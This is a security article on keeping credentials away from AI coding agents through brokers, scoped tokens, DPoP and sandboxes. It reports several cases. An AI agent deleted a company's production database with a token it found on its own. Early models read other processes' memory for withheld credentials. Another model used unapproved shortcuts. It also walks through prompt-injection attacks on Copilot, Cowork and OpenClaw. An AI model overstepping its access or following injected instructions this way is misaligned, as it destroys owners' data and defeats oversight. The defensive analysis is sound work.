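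An access rule can easily miss operations that destroy data but aren't labelled as deletions. fnox's sample rule for GitHub permits only HTTP GET, POST and PATCH requests, so it blocks the DELETE request that removes a repository. It would still allow a PATCH request that moves a branch back to an old commit, which discards the newer work from that branch.

A hijacked agent can also spend money through a broker. The thief who had METR's key used about $600,000 of model credits in three weeks, or roughly $1,200 an hour. At that rate, an agent working through a proxy for eight hours would spend about $9,500 without the key ever leaving the host. This calculation only illustrates the scale, since the thief had the key and a single sandbox might not be able to send requests that quickly. With a cloud account, the bill can keep growing after the sandbox closes, because a server the agent started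 will run until someone stops it.

Changes to code can last even longer. *Copilot or Coconspirator*, by the security researcher Khan, shows how an attacker could make GitHub's Copilot agent add a flaw to a project's automated build process. The attacker only had to write a legitimate-looking feature request that a maintainer would assign to Copilot. The request contained malicious instructions that the maintainer couldn't see, even in the raw text from GitHub's API. The attacker could then exploit the flaw from their own account, without Copilot or its credentials.

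Hostile instructions can also outlast a session. Anthropic warns that an injection may end up in an agent's memory, a project's instruction file or a shared folder, and that the agent will reload it each time it starts. The attacker loses the use of a brokered credential when the sandbox closes but may regain it when the developer next starts the agent.

The owner may not notice any of this from the service's logs because, as Anthropic points out, they show only a successful, authorised API call when a hijacked agent sends data out. A broker's log can help afterwards. For example, fnox records the method, domain and path of each request and which secret it used, so a developer who becomes suspicious can find out which repositories an agent read.

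### Does a broker solve credential theft?

Some vendors imply that a credential is safe if the agent cannot read it. Deno advertises "Secrets That Can't Be Stolen", and Infisical says of its proxy that the agent never saw the key, "so there is nothing to leak". DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* makes a more careful claim, that a broker turns theft into "at worst, an attempted misuse that scope and policy can still catch".

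These claims are largely right about the key itself. In Deno's example, injected code sends the placeholder to an attacker's domain, and the attacker gets a useless string. But this protection depends on conditions that the slogans leave out. Approved services must not return or store the key, permitted requests must not be able to create a new one, and the attacker must not be able to read the broker's memory or files.

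DataRobot's "at worst" also holds only if the scope and policy forbid the misuse. With the 40-repository token and a proxy that checks only the domain, both allow it, so the misuse succeeds. DataRobot rightly warns that an agent could bypass the broker with a token of its own, and it recommends blocking direct connections. Blocking them wouldn't have stopped the attack on Cowork, because the attacker's request went through the proxy and passed its check.

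Infisical's phrase "nothing to leak" is true only of the credential. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the owner's GitHub token stayed secret, but the private information it was supposed to protect was leaked.

A developer can quickly check a sandbox for real keys, but working out what a hijacked agent could still do takes much longer. The developer has to go through the token's permissions and the broker's rules and consider how an attacker could use each operation they allow.

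## How can the power of a credential be limited?

The service that issues a credential can limit what it permits, and a broker can refuse requests that the service would accept. The service's limits still apply if someone steals the credential or finds a way around the broker. The broker's limits can be much finer, because its owner can write rules that the service doesn't offer.

### Scope, audience and lifetime

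Narrowing the **scope** usually removes the most power. If a developer replaces the 40-repository token with a fine-grained GitHub token for `example/app`, the new token can't be used to access the other 39 repositories. GitHub enforces this limit whether a request comes from a proxy, a script in the sandbox or a thief's laptop.

A scope can only be as narrow as the service allows. On GitHub, permission to write to a repository's contents covers all of its branches, so a token that lets an agent push a bug fix to a new branch also lets it push to the main one. To prevent that, the repository's owner has to set up branch protection, which is a separate setting.

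The right scope also changes from task to task. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a proposed broker design, gives the example of an agent that needs to write to Slack for one task and administer GitHub for the next. If the agent always has both credentials, it has administrator access to GitHub even when it only needs to post a message. A new token for each task avoids this, but some program has to obtain those tokens.

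A token's **audience** is the service or services that should accept it. Audiences matter most in companies where one authorization server issues tokens for many internal services. Without an audience, a hacked service could take a token an agent sent it and use it at another service. An audience adds no protection in the bug-fix task, since a GitHub token already works only at GitHub.

A short **lifetime** limits how long a stolen credential works. Hartman's sample request is for a token that lasts 60 seconds. An agent that needed a valid token throughout an eight-hour run would use 480 of them. A thief who copied one could use it for at most a minute, which is still long enough to push code. A short lifetime also doesn't stop a hijacked agent that can request new tokens.

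### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

OAuth's token exchange standard (RFC 8693) lets a program give an authorization server one token and receive a different one. A broker can use it to keep a broad token on the host and obtain a narrow one for each task. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) explains that an exchange can identify both a "subject", the person on whose behalf the program acts, and an "actor", the program itself. The service can then record that an agent acted for the developer. If the agent uses the developer's own token, the service's log shows only the developer.

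Some services have their own ways to issue limited credentials. Hartman lists temporary keys on AWS, short-lived access tokens on Google Cloud, and tokens for GitHub Apps, which are programs registered with GitHub that have their own identity. A company could install a GitHub App on all 40 repositories and have its broker request a token for only `example/app` when the bug-fix task starts.

Often there is no token to exchange. Posta points out in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that a company's login server can't produce one for GitHub, Slack, Salesforce or Jira, so each user has to approve the access in a browser and the broker has to store the resulting tokens. A newer method called ID-JAG lets the login server approve the access under an administrator's rules, without asking each user. Few providers support it so far, and tokens still have to be stored.

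### Tying a token to a key

A sender-constrained token works only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key. The OAuth standard for this is RFC 9449, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, designed to make stolen tokens useless. It works like this:

1. The client creates a key pair. When it asks for a token, it includes its public key in a short signed statement called a proof.
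2. The authorization server issues an access token and links it to that public key.
3. For every request to the service, the client signs a new proof with its private key.
4. The service checks the signature, confirms that the key is the one linked to the token, and compares the proof with the request.

A proof for opening a pull request would contain data like this:

```
{
  "jti": "<a unique ID>",
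  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.example.com/repos/example/app/pulls",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "ath": "<a hash of the access token>"
}
```

In the proof, `htm` is the request's method, `htu` its address and `iat` the time of signing. Someone who finds the token in a log file can't use it, because they can't sign a proof. For the same reason, a hacked service that receives the token can't use it elsewhere. Fett and colleagues consider this simpler than restricting each token's audience, which many organisations have found too cumbersome.

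DPoP helps much less when the attacker controls a program that can use the private key. In a web application, for example, a hostile script in the page can use the application's key to sign anything. Fett and colleagues treat this problem as out of scope because they see no feasible defence except keeping hostile code out of the page. An agent's sandbox can't rely on that defence, because its purpose is to run commands that a model chose after reading untrusted text.

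How much DPoP helps therefore depends on where the private key is:

| Location of the private key | What a hijacked agent can do |
|---|---|
| In the sandbox, with the token | Copy both and use them anywhere until the token expires |
| In hardware or a program outside the sandbox that signs any proof | Get proofs signed for as long as it can reach the key |
| In a broker that also holds the token | Make only the requests that the broker permits |

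In Hartman's design, the agent creates the key pair itself. He acknowledges that a thief who takes both the token and the key defeats the protection. A hijacked agent that can print the token can probably print the key too, so his design protects best against leaks after the token leaves the sandbox.

An attacker may not need lasting access to the key. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who signs proofs with future dates on a work computer and uses them later on another machine. In a sandbox, an attacker could sign 60 proofs in a few seconds, one for each minute of a token's last hour, and copy them out with the token. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so the attacker could later use each one to open a pull request with any text. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service supplied.

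All of this requires the service to check proofs. According to Posta, no such check exists for GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys, or the overwhelming majority of OAuth tokens for commercial web services. A developer who wants to protect a GitHub token today has to use other limits.

### Should the agent receive a short-lived token?

Hartman describes two main ways for a broker to give an agent access. The broker can act as a gateway that keeps all the credentials and adds them to the agent's requests, as an injecting proxy does. Or it can use a long-lived credential to get a short-lived, narrow token and hand that to the agent, which calls the service directly.

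Hartman recommends the short-lived token wherever the service can issue one. The gateway is for services that can't issue one or don't check DPoP proofs. For old services that support neither short lifetimes nor narrow scopes, the draft also allows a broker to hand over the long-lived credential and revoke it after the task. Hartman discourages this because the credential stays valid if the revocation fails.

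The proposal is far from being a standard. In August 2026, the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, listed it as an individual draft with no working group or other official stream behind it. The only version at that point was the one Hartman had posted in March. It was due to expire on 30 September, and no replacement seems to have appeared. In July, Sweeney posted a separate individual draft that also keeps OAuth tokens away from agents and gives agents permissions tied to specific operations and resources.

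Posta argues that most companies should reverse Hartman's preference and put the gateway first. He has a commercial interest because he works on agentgateway, which is such a gateway, but his main argument is still good. A short-lived token needs DPoP to be safe in an agent's memory, and most services don't check DPoP. Without that check, the agent has an ordinary bearer token with a short lifetime.

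| | Gateway keeps the credential | Agent receives a short-lived token |
|---|---|---|
| **What a hijacked agent can copy** | Nothing that works outside the gateway | A token that works until it expires |
| **What the broker can log** | Every request and response | Each token it issues, but not what the agent does with it |
| **Which services it suits** | Any service whose requests the gateway can handle | Services that issue short-lived, narrow tokens |
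| **Delay** | An extra network hop for every request | One extra exchange for each token |
| **If the broker stops** | Requests fail immediately | Requests fail when the current token expires |

A gateway can log each request the agent makes, whereas a broker that issues a short-lived token can log only the permission it granted. The broker's log might show that the agent was allowed to read 40 repositories, but not which ones it read. The owner has to get that from the service's own logs, if the service provides them. A gateway can also refuse the next request if the last one looked suspicious, while a broker that has handed over a token can only try to revoke it.

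A gateway can work with a service that doesn't support short-lived tokens, but it must understand the requests sent to it, so it has trouble with signed requests, pinned certificates and databases. A short-lived token works with any client that accepts an ordinary token, including clients whose traffic a gateway can't intercept.

Hartman rates the gateway's delay as high but gives no measurements. An extra hop on the same machine should take well under a millisecond. A gateway in another region could add a noticeable delay to each request, which would matter for a program that makes thousands of small requests, but much less for an agent that waits several seconds for its model between requests.

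Short-lived tokens are also vulnerable to outages, although he lists only the gateway, and not the token, as having a single point of failure. His broker issues no tokens when its policy component, credential store or audit log is down, and nobody can renew an old token. With 60-second tokens, an outage would stop every agent within about a minute. Hour-long tokens would let agents keep working through a short outage, but a thief could also use a stolen one for up to an hour.

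The two designs also work together. A gateway can hold a GitHub App token that covers only `example/app`, so the agent has no token to copy and GitHub enforces the scope even if the gateway allows a request it should block. For the bug-fix task, this is better than either design alone. Giving the agent the short-lived token makes sense when a gateway can't handle the traffic and the token is narrow enough that a thief could do little with it.

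### A request through CapSeal

CapSeal, the broker by Jin and colleagues that runs SSH commands on the host, also handles HTTP requests. It checks much more than the domain. Before an agent can use a credential, it has to obtain a handle, which is a reference to one permitted kind of request:

1. **Registration.** The agent connects over a Unix socket and opens a session. The broker asks the operating system who is calling.
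2. **Request for a capability.** The agent names the credential it wants to use, without seeing its value, and the requests it wants to make. One of the paper's examples is a POST request to a single path on `api.example.com`, with a body that follows a particular schema.
3. **Policy.** The broker grants the handle, refuses it or requires further approval.
4. **Invocation.** The agent sends the handle and the content of its request. It adds a sequence number, a random value and a timestamp, so that nobody can replay the message.
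5. **Execution.** The broker checks the session, the expiry time and the number of calls so far. It then checks the method, host, path, size, headers and body. If everything matches, it adds the credential, sends the request and removes any credentials from the response.
6. **Audit.** The broker records the decision in a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so later changes to an old entry are detectable.

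A handle for opening the pull request might have these limits:

```
method:   POST
host:     api.github.com
path:     /repos/example/app/pulls
body:     title, head, base and body; base must be "main"
quota:    1 request
expires:  after 1 hour
```

This is close to the capability that Hardy proposed for Tymshare's compiler. But the agent requests its own limits in step 2, and a hijacked agent can request `example/payroll`, so the protection comes from the policy in step 3, which somebody has to write. A policy that granted every reasonable-looking request would leave the agent with the same access as before.

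The HTTP **method** is a crude way to distinguish reading from writing. Git uses POST requests both to fetch and to push code over HTTPS. GitHub's GraphQL API, which `gh` uses for many commands, takes both reads and writes as POST requests to one path, so a broker has to read the request body to tell them apart.

A **body schema** lists the fields that a request may contain and the type of each. For the pull request, it can reject unexpected fields and any target branch other than `main`. It can't detect somebody's salary in the description, because that is ordinary text in a permitted field.

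CapSeal also rejects authorization headers that the agent supplies. This rule should block the method used in the Cowork file theft, where the attacker supplied their own key.

**Quotas** limit how much damage permitted requests can do. In one of the paper's SSH examples, the broker returns at most 2,048 bytes of output from each command. With a quota of ten commands, a hijacked agent could read about 20 kilobytes, which is enough for a password file but not for a customer database. A quota on model requests would limit the bill from an agent stuck in a loop. The owner has to set a quota above what the task needs, so it can't prevent a single harmful request.

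The handle works only in the session that obtained it, so a thief who copies it to another machine can't use it there. Any command that can communicate through the agent's session can still use it.

### What CapSeal's tests measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems in which the agent had the credentials. They used fixed prompts and scripted programs to test six scenarios, three for HTTP and three for SSH. For each protocol, one prompt asked for legitimate work, one tried to get the agent to reveal the key, and one tried to get it to use the key at the wrong place or for the wrong command.

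| | Baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| **HTTP key leaked** | 100% | 0% |
| **SSH key leaked** | 0% | 0% |
| **Unauthorised use (HTTP and SSH)** | 0% | 0% |
| **Legitimate work completed** | 100% | 100% |

The broker kept the key out of the agent's output in these tests, cutting HTTP leaks from 100% to 0%. This is weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker, because nobody adapted the prompts after an attack failed.

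The results for unauthorised use don't show that CapSeal prevents misuse. The baselines, which lacked CapSeal, also scored 0%, so the attack failed for some other reason. A useful test needs an attack that succeeds against the baseline. Even if the results are taken at face value, their 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 3.7%, which is what 100 trials without a success would give. The SSH leak test has the same weakness. The tests also counted only requests outside the permitted scope, so they don't measure how much harm an agent could do within it.

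The speed results are more informative. Over 500 trials, the median HTTP request took 0.160 milliseconds without a broker and 0.309 with CapSeal, a difference of 0.149 milliseconds. For SSH commands, CapSeal added 0.208 milliseconds to about 7.5, not counting the time to log in.

CapSeal nearly doubled the request time because the HTTP target was on the same machine. A request over the internet that takes 100 milliseconds would become about 0.15% slower. This suggests that a local broker's checks add almost no delay, but the result doesn't apply to a gateway on another machine, where most of the delay would come from the network.

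CapSeal was also faster than two other kinds of protection that check agents' actions. Those added 0.232 and 0.736 milliseconds to an HTTP request. Jin and colleagues tested simplified versions of both, which they built from public descriptions, so the delays in the original systems may differ.

### Asking a person

A broker can require a person's approval before it carries out a request. Anthropic measured a 93% approval rate for prompts in Claude Code, but most of those requests were probably harmless and rightly approved, so the rate doesn't show how often people approve dangerous ones. The same rate could come from users who refused 7% of prompts at random, and so let through 93% of hostile requests, or from users who read every prompt carefully and might have let through none.

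Anthropic observed that people paid less attention as prompts accumulated, which is stronger evidence against relying on approval. Experienced users also turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, although they interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking each step. This works only if they notice the trouble in time, and a single request can be enough to publish a private file.

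One remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. Anthropic added a sandbox in which Claude Code can change files in the project without asking but has no network access by default, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. Auto mode, which leaves approval to a separate model, blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude does more than the user wanted.

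Under Hartman's draft, only riskier requests go to a person for approval. By default, they are refused if nobody answers within five minutes. To keep people alert, he suggests limiting the number of prompts, adding pauses after several approvals in a row, and occasionally sending test prompts that make a harmless request look suspicious. He concedes that these measures can't fully solve the problem.

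Another weakness of Hartman's design is that a hijacked agent could persuade the person who approves its requests. The agent has to explain each request in writing, and the approver sees the explanation. Hartman forbids the policy component from considering it, because a hijacked agent could write a convincing one. He concludes that this removes the risk entirely, but it doesn't protect the approver. A safer approval prompt would show only facts that the broker has checked, such as the repository, the branch and the text that the agent wants to publish.

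### Ending one session's access

If an agent uses a developer's own token, revoking that token also breaks every other tool that uses it. A developer who only suspects that the agent has gone wrong may hesitate to do that.

Claude Cowork avoids this with the session token, which its proxy has checked for since the file theft. According to Anthropic, this token has fewer permissions than the user's own credentials and can be revoked without affecting them. The user can therefore cut off one virtual machine and stay logged in everywhere else.

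*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that ends access automatically. The platform gives each agent its own network identity when it starts and deletes that identity when the agent stops, which by default happens after five idle minutes. The agent's files remain for the next session, so any ordinary token it had saved there would remain too. The paper includes no security tests.

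Revocation helps only once somebody notices a problem. The thief who took METR's model key used it for three weeks, and an easier way to revoke the key would not have shortened that. Hartman says revocation can also take time to take effect, because services may cache the fact that a token was valid. A short lifetime addresses both problems, because the token expires even if nobody notices anything wrong.

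### Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator*, from November 2026, combines several of these limits. It adapts passkeys, a replacement for passwords. A passkey is a key pair for one website, often stored in secure hardware on a phone or laptop. The browser identifies the website asking for a signature, so an impostor can't trick the owner into logging in to the wrong site. Agents can't use passkeys directly because a person has to confirm each login.

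In Ganesan's design, a program called the authenticator runs outside the agent's sandbox and keeps a separate hardware-protected key for each service. The developer first signs a mandate with an ordinary passkey. It lists the services and actions that the agent may use, when the permission ends, and which actions need fresh approval. To open a pull request, the agent would then go through these steps:

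1. The agent asks to open a pull request in `example/app`.
2. The harness tells the authenticator which service is at the other end of the connection. The agent can't choose this.
3. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate.
4. If the mandate requires approval for this action, the developer sees a summary on their phone and signs it with their passkey. The signature covers that one action.
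5. The authenticator signs the request for access with the agent's key.
6. The service checks the signatures and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

The token in the last step uses DPoP, but the weakness is smaller here because the authenticator checks the mandate before it signs. A hijacked agent can still get signatures for anything the mandate allows. It also isn't clear how a service would confirm that the final request matches the summary on the developer's phone. An ordinary DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body, so the text of the pull request could change after approval unless the design adds another check.

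Ganesan expects that the design would have contained the GitHub MCP attack, because the mandate would have named the repositories the agent could use. This benefit comes from the narrow scope, not the hardware, so a fine-grained token for the public repository would have given much the same protection in 2025. The hardware helps against malicious software that searches a developer's disk for keys, because the disk holds none to copy.

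Nobody has built the full system, and Ganesan reports no measurements. He acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked the hardware for a signature, so the authenticator has to check this in software, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. Approval fatigue also remains a problem. The greatest obstacle may be adoption, since services would have to accept mandates and agents' keys. If a service doesn't, the authenticator can obtain an ordinary token through a broker, but the developer then has only the limits that exist today.

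### What each limit removes from the 40-repository token

The developer's token permits 120 combinations of operation and repository, counting only reading, pushing and opening pull requests. The bug-fix task needs three of these. The table shows each limit applied on its own to a token that the agent uses through a proxy.

| Limit | Combinations left | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy checks only the domain | 120 | Nothing |
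| Audience restricted to GitHub | 120 | Nothing, because the token already works only there |
| One-hour lifetime | 120 | A leaked copy soon stops working, but the proxy can get a new token |
| DPoP, if GitHub supported it | 120 | A leaked copy doesn't work without the key |
| Token for `example/app` only | 3 | GitHub enforces the limit even without the proxy |
| Proxy allows reading anywhere, writing only in `example/app` | 42 | The agent can still read the payroll repository |
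| Proxy allows only `example/app` | 3 | The limit fails if someone steals the token |
| Quota of one push and one pull request | 120 | The agent can make only one of each, in any repository |
| Approval for every write | 120 | 80 of them need a person's consent |
| Separate session token | 120 | The developer can end the agent's access without losing their own |

The 42 combinations are read access to 40 repositories plus two kinds of write access to `example/app`. This rule would still let a hijacked agent copy payroll data into a branch of `example/app`, where everyone with access to that repository could read it.

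Only the limits on repositories reduce the number an attacker can reach to three, so they should come first. Preferably, they should be set both at GitHub and in the proxy, so that a mistake in one doesn't restore access to the other 39. A short lifetime and a separate session token then reduce how long an attacker can use the remaining access, and a quota reduces how often.

The task needs the last three combinations, so they have to stay. A hijacked agent can use them to push a branch with a hidden flaw and open a pull request with an innocent title. A person who reviews the change before merging it may catch the flaw, and one review of the finished work is more likely to get proper attention than dozens of approval prompts along the way. The review can come too late if GitHub Actions automatically runs the new branch's code and gives it the repository's secrets. The owner should keep those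 secrets away from unreviewed branches, because otherwise the agent could use the automated tests to do things its own token no longer allows.

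## What must be trusted for a broker to work?

The agent never sees the credential only as long as all of these conditions hold:

1. The agent can't read the broker's memory, its files or the keychain it uses.
2. The agent can't change the broker's rules or turn off its own sandbox.
3. The agent can't act as the operating-system user that runs the broker, or as an administrator.
4. The agent can't reach any other copy of the credential.

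The first and third are much easier to meet when the broker runs on a separate machine. On a single machine, both depend on the operating system and its configuration.

### A proxy on the agent's own machine

Infisical's *Local Agent Proxy* describes a command that starts a proxy beside an agent on the developer's computer and stops it when the agent exits. The proxy logs in as the developer and loads the real secrets into its memory. Because the agent and the proxy run as the same user, the agent could often inspect the proxy unless there is further protection. In several cases, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview read the memory of other processes and obtained credentials that Anthropic had withheld from the model.

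Infisical therefore puts the agent in a sandbox, which it considers the real security boundary. The agent can read most of the disk, but not `~/.aws`, `~/.ssh`, Infisical's own directory and about a dozen other places. It also can't query the keychain or write to the blocked places. Without the write restriction, an agent started from the home directory could add a key to `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`, the list of keys that may log in to the machine.

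How much of this works depends on the machine:

| Machine | What happens | Can a program bypass the proxy? |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | The system's built-in sandbox allows outgoing connections only to the proxy | No |
| Linux with a private network for the sandbox | The sandbox has no network interface | No |
| Linux without one | Infisical prints a warning and shares the host's network | Yes |
| Linux where the sandbox can't start, such as a standard Ubuntu 24.04 | The command refuses to run | – |
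| Windows | The command refuses to run unless the developer turns the sandbox off | Yes |

In the third case, the agent's access to files is still limited. With the sandbox off, the agent can read the keychain and the credential files, so a hijacked agent doesn't need the proxy.

Infisical also removes the variable that tells programs where to find the ssh-agent socket, but the socket stays open. On Linux, a program that found the path some other way might still be able to connect, so this is worth testing.

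### Separate user accounts

Claw Patrol, a proxy for HTTPS, SSH and PostgreSQL connections, can use separate accounts instead of a sandbox. Its *Security Model* describes a local mode in which the agent normally runs under the developer's everyday account and the proxy runs under its own unprivileged account. In this mode, the agent can't open the proxy's credential database or replace its program file. Getting the access token for the proxy's dashboard requires `sudo`, which runs a command as administrator after asking for a password.

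Some machines let a user run `sudo` without a password. If the agent's account can do this, the agent could read the credential database with one command, which Claw Patrol warns "defeats the entire model". The proxy can't prevent this, so the developer has to check that the account doesn't have passwordless `sudo`. The account also mustn't have another way to get root access, such as through Docker's control socket.

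Separate accounts protect the proxy's files but not the developer's. The agent can still open the developer's SSH keys and cloud logins, though Infisical's sandbox would block access to most of them. A developer who wants both kinds of protection has to combine separate accounts with the sandbox.

In Claw Patrol's remote mode, the proxy runs on another machine, and the agent's machine holds only a credential for joining the connection, so even an agent with administrator rights on its own machine can't read the real credentials. A copied joining credential works only from the network addresses that the agent's machine registered, though an attacker behind the same router may share one of them.

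Claw Patrol calls remote mode strictly stronger, and *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* shows why. In it, Bhinder (2026), of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, advises other developers to keep credentials outside the sandbox, on the assumption that the sandbox will eventually fail. If Infisical's local sandbox fails, the real secrets are still on the same machine as the agent, in the memory of a program that belongs to the same user.

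### The keychain and its fallback

A keychain controls access for each application. On Linux servers without a keychain service, Docker Sandboxes instead stores secrets in a file under `~/.config/com.docker.sandboxes`, which any program running as the developer can read. Docker prints a notice when it does this.

An agent inside Docker's virtual machine can't see that file unless someone shares the home directory or `~/.config` with it. An agent running directly on the server could read it. Judging by its published list of blocked paths, Infisical's sandbox wouldn't prevent that, because the list covers the settings of `gh` and Google Cloud but not Docker's fallback directory.

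A keychain doesn't protect credentials either if the agent is allowed to use it. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* describes an experiment in which Okta's researchers gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent, full access to a computer, including the user's iCloud Keychain. Posing as an attacker who had taken over the user's Telegram account, they eventually got the agent to reveal an OAuth token. An agent without direct access to the keychain can still get a token by running a program that has access, as with `gh auth token`.

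### Who can change the rules?

A developer can turn off Infisical's sandbox with a command-line flag or an environment variable, but not in `.infisical.json`, the project's settings file. Infisical chose this so that nobody could disable the sandbox for a whole team by committing a file.

The same file can still set the project, the environment, the folder of secrets and the Infisical server. It sits in the project folder, where the agent can write, so a hijacked agent could change which secrets the next run loads, for example by switching from the test environment to production. This is an inference from the documented settings, and there seem to be no reports of such an attack. Command-line flags override the file, so a developer can prevent this by passing these values as flags on every run.

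Claude Code has had vulnerabilities of this kind. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of project files that took effect before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a settings file in a cloned repository defined a command that Claude Code ran at start-up. Anthropic fixed all three by reading such files only after the user agrees. A broker that reads settings from the project needs the same precaution.

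Claude Code also has a process outside the sandbox that controls whether each command runs inside it. According to Anthropic, a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. Cowork originally ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine, so no outside process could make an exception.

If the broker has a web dashboard, the agent mustn't be able to use it. Claw Patrol requires a password or an approved user identity for every management page, even on a private network, because the agent's machine stores its network identity in an ordinary directory. Anyone who copies that directory can join the network as that machine, so being on the network doesn't show that a request comes from the operator.

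### Secrets that were there before the broker

When a developer installs Claw Patrol on a machine already in use, it offers to import the credentials it recognises and delete the originals. The agent can still read any credentials that Claw Patrol doesn't recognise or that the developer decides not to move.

The agent can still read several places where credentials may be stored, although Infisical describes its blocked paths as everywhere that credentials live. It can read the project folder, including any `.env` file, and `~/.claude` and `~/.codex`, where the agents may keep their own login tokens. Infisical removes variables from the agent's environment if their names contain words such as `TOKEN` or `PASSWORD`, but the agent can still read any line in `~/.bashrc` that sets one. The filter would not remove a variable called `DATABASE_URL`, even if it contained a database password.

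These leftovers can do harm without an attacker. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It searched unrelated files, found an API token for the database's host, Railway, and used it. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them, according to Chandler (2026), *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

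Railway confirms the main facts. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's disk and that nobody had told it to delete anything. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. Deletions made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but the API deleted the data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

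The accounts differ on the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the backups as lost too and mentions a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway recovered all the data. The founder of PocketOS blamed Railway's security, and Railway had reason to defend it, but both say the agent found the token by itself.

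A broker wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent didn't need one to make the call. By default, Infisical's proxy forwards requests unchanged to services it has no rule for, so if the token had been in a file outside the blocked paths, the agent could have made the same call through the proxy. Infisical's option to block such services would have stopped it.

Telling an agent not to use credentials it finds is weak protection. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it impossible tasks on a graphical desktop with a forbidden shortcut available, such as credentials for getting past a login page. The model was slightly less likely than its predecessor to take the most blatant shortcuts, but it used other unapproved workarounds more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged them.

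Agents are also good at finding secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports a test in which GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and pointed an agent at it. The agent had no secret scanner, only ordinary commands such as `git` and `grep`. In every run where it investigated, it found eight of the nine, including an AWS key deleted in the next commit. It started looking within 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. However, the agent was built for security testing, and even the prompts that didn't mention credentials asked about the repository's security, so the test doesn't show how often a coding agent would look for secrets.

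### What one broker puts at risk

A shared broker puts all of a company's credentials in one place, so an attacker no longer has to collect them from many machines. According to Claw Patrol, anyone who takes over its host or its user account gets every credential it injects. If 50 developers each use six credentials, an attacker who breaks into a shared broker gets 300, while one who breaks into a local proxy on a single laptop gets six. But the local proxy is much closer to the agent, and people probably maintain 50 laptops less carefully than one server.

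A shared broker must also prevent one agent from using another's credentials. Claw Patrol selects credentials based on the connection a request arrives on, not on anything in the request, so an agent can't get another agent's credentials by claiming to be that agent.

The proxy's certificate authority (CA) is another target, because a thief with its private key could impersonate websites to the sandbox. On Linux, Infisical creates a new CA in memory for each run. On a Mac, `gh` and many other tools written in Go accept only certificates that the system trusts, so Infisical reuses one CA and adds it to the developer's login keychain. The developer's browser would presumably trust it too, even when no agent is running. According to a diagram in the documentation, the CA's private key is never written to disk, but the same document says elsewhere that the key is in `~/.infisical`, which the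 sandbox blocks. A developer can refuse the keychain prompt, but then `gh` and similar tools won't work through the proxy.

The broker's logs need protection as well. Even a log with only addresses can reveal the names of private repositories or customers. Some services, such as Telegram, put the key in the address, so the log would contain the real key if the proxy recorded the address after filling in the key.

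Infisical logs individual requests only if the developer turns this on. Its sample command puts the log in `/tmp`, where an agent on a Mac can write, so a hijacked agent could edit the record of its own requests. Unless the developer also turns on debugging, the log leaves out requests to services without a rule, so it would not include a call like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

### How reliable is the broker's own code?

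According to Bhinder, a bug can make a broker leak the key, use the wrong one, or "fail open", which means letting requests through when a check doesn't work.

Anthropic's experience suggests that such bugs are more likely in custom components. Its products rely on hypervisors, which run virtual machines; gVisor, which shields the host's kernel from a container; and seccomp, a Linux filter for the requests programs make to the kernel. Anthropic reports that all of these held. In the Cowork file theft, a proxy Anthropic had written itself failed. It now advises developers to be wary of custom components, because attackers have tested the established ones for much longer.

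The comparison between the proxy and the hypervisor isn't quite fair. The proxy correctly applied a rule that was too broad, whereas the hypervisor didn't have to determine whether an upload to Anthropic's own API was legitimate. Even a broker built entirely from established software would need rules written for the task, and those rules will have had the least testing.

TRM Labs started from existing software, Infisical's Agent Vault, which couldn't read the company's secrets because they were kept in HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secret store. Bhinder had Claude Opus 4.8 add the missing support and tested it rather than relying on the model's report that it worked. He first wrote down what a user should be able to do. After every meaningful change, a demonstration sent a request through the proxy, checked that the real credential arrived, changed the secret in HashiCorp Vault and checked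 that the new one arrived too.

Other AI agents, told to assume the code was wrong, then reviewed it. They found a database error that would have stopped the service from starting. They also found that the broker never checked its own login token at startup, so a bad token would have caused a silent failure later. Bhinder decided which findings to act on.

This is a sensible process, and the demonstration is easy to copy. His account shows that careful review finds mistakes in a broker, but not that it finds the ones an attacker would use. Most of the problems he lists are ordinary reliability bugs, and he doesn't describe an attempt to steal a credential through the finished broker. When he wrote, Infisical hadn't yet accepted the code into Agent Vault.

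### Checks with a dummy credential

An operator can test most of the conditions without risking a real secret. The operator stores a long random string in the broker as if it were an API key, and runs a small test server that accepts the string and records the headers of each request. A normal request from the sandbox should reach the server with the random string in it. If it doesn't, the results of the other checks are meaningless.

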